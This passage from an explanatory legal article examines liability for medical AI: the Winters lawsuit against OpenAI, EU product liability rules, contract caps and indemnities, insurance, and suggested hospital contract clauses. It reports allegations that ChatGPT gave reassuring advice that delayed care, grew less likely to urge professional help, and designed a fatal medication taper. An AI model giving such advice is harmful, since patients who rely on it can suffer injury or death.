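- negligence through breaking California's laws on practising medicine without a licence and on AI that implies it has one
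- unfair competition
- invasion of privacy
- a claim against Altman personally, for taking charge of safety testing and rushing it

The failure-to-warn claims depend on a line at the bottom of the screen that reads "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." Some early replies also advised him to consult a professional, but the complaint alleges that this advice became rarer as the conversations grew longer.

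OpenAI's spokesman replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, and that treating chatbots as the full explanation for people's medical decisions "oversimplifies a much bigger challenge". According to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026), the company also cited its terms of service, which say that ChatGPT is not a medical device. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

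Winters has an advantage over a headache patient because he alleges that the advice to keep still helped cause his clots. A chatbot cannot cause an aneurysm, so a headache patient would have to prove that the delay in getting care worsened the outcome. Winters must still show that he would have sought care without ChatGPT's reassurance. He says in his complaint that relatives urged him to seek care, and OpenAI may argue that he chose to ignore them. California reduces damages by the patient's share of the fault, so if a jury valued his loss at $2 million and found him 30% at fault, he would receive $1.4 million.

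He also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from diagnosing, to have it end conversations when someone needs immediate medical help, and to pause the company's consumer health products until outsiders have audited them. OpenAI launched Health in ChatGPT the day after he sued (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). The audit is the most sensible of these requests. A chatbot that simply ended the conversation could leave someone with a thunderclap headache without the one useful piece of advice, which is to go to hospital now.

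The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reported that the case was the first over harmful medical advice from a general chatbot, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) had described a similar suit in May over a student's overdose. The parents of a woman with epilepsy later sued OpenAI as well, alleging that ChatGPT designed the schedule on which she reduced her medication before she died (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

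As of early December 2026, there is no reported ruling on Winters's claims. California has grouped a number of other GPT-4o suits before one San Francisco court under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Tech Justice Law, *Case Update*). A ruling there on whether ChatGPT is a product, which the title does not settle, would probably affect Winters's case. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, and their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice.

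### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), software, including AI, is a product. American courts are still arguing about whether it is. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under a 1985 directive. Lawyers will probably argue about which date counts as the date a product was put on the market when it is software that runs on a company's servers and changes every few weeks.

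Member states have until the same day to write the directive into national law, and patients will sue under that law. If a country is late, a patient there cannot normally rely on the directive against a private company, although the courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. A developer therefore has to check the law in each country where it sells.

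The directive covers defective products but not the careless use of products that work properly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and later did so. So a claim that a hospital used an agent badly still depends on each country's ordinary law.

### A missed case of giant cell arteritis under the directive

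Suppose a company launches a headache app in the EU in January 2027. A 74-year-old woman tells the app she has a new headache. It recommends painkillers without asking about chewing or eyesight. Nine days later, giant cell arteritis blinds her in one eye.

She has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, considering how the company presented it and who was likely to use it. If a product is meant to prevent harm, its failure to do so also counts. The app's failure to ask a 74-year-old with a new headache about her eyesight is strong evidence of a defect. If the app had asked and she had correctly answered that her sight and jaw were fine, her case would be much weaker, because many people with the disease lack the typical symptoms.

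Under the directive, once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose the conversation log, the rules for choosing questions and the test results in older people, while protecting trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the app was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the app obviously malfunctioned or broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so to rely on broken safety rules in early 2027 she would have to show a breach of device law.

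Causation is easier to prove than in an American court. If the app was defective and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. Blindness is the typical harm of untreated giant cell arteritis. If the technology makes a defect, causation or both excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, she need only show that they are likely for the court to presume them. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with medical records showing that she had lost her sight before she opened the app.

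A company can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist at launch. It cannot do so if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. For example, if an update in April removed the app's question about eyesight, the company is still liable.

The model supplier is also liable if the language model was defective, and a hospital that substantially modifies the agent without the developer's involvement becomes liable as a manufacturer. If the woman's family doctor also missed the disease, the app's developer still owes her the full amount and has to recover the doctor's share separately. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible, but she normally cannot sue more than ten years after the launch.

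The developer's best argument may be that information, rather than software, harmed the patient. Under the new directive's preamble, information is not a product, and in *Krone* (2021) the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice did not make a newspaper defective. The comparison seems weak, because the software questions patients and applies rules to their answers, which a newspaper does not do. No court has yet ruled on this argument under the new directive.

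Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the older European directive. It is unclear whether the act covers software sold without a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the act.

### What a contract can and cannot shift

A contract between a hospital and a developer determines which of them ultimately bears the cost, but it does not bind the patient, who never signed it. The most important terms are the liability cap, which limits what one party must pay the other, and the indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's losses.

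Suppose a developer charges $300,000 a year and caps its liability at one year's fees. The hospital settles a missed haemorrhage for $3 million, and the developer was 60% at fault. Without the cap, the hospital could seek $1.8 million from the developer. If the cap covers this kind of claim, the hospital gets $300,000 and bears the other $2.7 million.

If a hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer for all claims arising from clinical use, and a patient wins $3 million from the developer, the hospital ultimately pays. The AMA objects to such clauses in its framework.

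Disclaimers aimed at patients are less effective. American courts generally do not let makers of defective products disclaim liability for injuries, and in *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963) the California Supreme Court struck down a hospital's waiver of liability for negligence. The EU directive forbids such disclaimers. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence, although two companies can still agree which of them will pay.

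The developer usually has a second contract, with the model supplier, which may not cover everything the developer has promised the hospital. If a small developer promises the hospital $5 million of cover but its supplier's liability stops at a year's fees, it may be unable to keep that promise. American courts tend not to hold the supplier of a non-defective component liable for the finished product unless the supplier took a substantial part in designing that product. Suppliers may also restrict medical uses. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, barred tailored medical advice without the involvement of a licensed professional, so the maker of a patient app with no clinician involved could be in breach of its supply contract.

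Logs and notices of model changes affect who wins a lawsuit. OpenAI no longer offers the model that Winters used, or the version of ChatGPT Health in the disputed triage test. If nobody can rerun the model, the stored conversation is the main evidence. A contract should therefore require the parties to keep logs for as long as a patient can sue, which is much longer than the six months the AI Act requires. It should also require them to keep the old version available for testing, or at least to keep its test results.

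### The dispute over control, and what insurers will cover

Brian Anderson, who described the standoff between hospitals and AI laboratories, told Tanner that hospitals are deeply concerned about agents in high-risk uses. They fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records, and that clinicians may not know why it made a decision. The hospitals have a fair point about decisions they cannot see or change, but the laboratories cannot supervise how a night shift uses an agent. A contract can therefore make each side pay for the failures it could have prevented.

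Anderson also said that Utah is considering shared liability, and that Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has obtained malpractice insurance. He sees this as a sign that technology companies may accept part of the risk. Doctronic's policy shows that an insurer will cover one medical AI service, but renewing a prescription is a much narrower task than assessing a headache, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. An insurer might charge far more to cover triage, or refuse to cover it.

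Other insurers are moving to exclude AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for claims linked to any use of AI. General liability policies often exclude professional services already, so a hospital's general policy could exclude the agent while its malpractice policy covers only people. The hospital should ask each insurer in writing whether it would pay a claim for a haemorrhage that the agent missed with no clinician involved.

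The total limit matters more for software than for a single doctor, because one fault can affect many patients. Suppose a developer's policy pays up to $3 million per claim and $6 million a year, and a faulty update leads to four missed haemorrhages, each resulting in a $2.5 million claim. Each claim is below the per-claim limit, but together they come to $10 million, so $4 million is uninsured.

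### Clauses to settle before launch

| Clause | What the hospital should agree |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Names headache and suspected stroke, the users and the setting, so that the developer cannot later call ordinary use misuse |
| Evidence | Test results for the exact version supplied, and the right to run and publish the hospital's own tests |
| Model changes | A fixed version, at least 60 days' notice of a change, and the right to refuse it until retesting is complete |
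| Access | Which records the agent may read, what it may do without approval, and who pays if it goes further |
| Logs | Who keeps them, for how long, and how quickly each side must hand them over after a claim |
| Incidents | Notice within one working day of any serious miss, including those at other hospitals |
| Liability cap | A separate, much higher cap for injury to patients |
| Indemnities | The developer covers defects in the agent, the hospital covers its own misuse, and neither covers the other's negligence |
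| Insurance | Minimum limits per claim and per year, no AI exclusion, and cover for claims made after the contract ends |
| Suspension | The right to switch the agent off at once, without penalty |

The 60 days is a suggestion, and a hospital that can retest faster needs less time. A small hospital that lacks the bargaining power to get every clause should insist on the logs, the notice of model changes and the right to suspend, which protect patients and cost the developer little. If the developer will not raise its liability cap, the hospital can ask its own insurer to price the difference and compare the total with the cost of another product.
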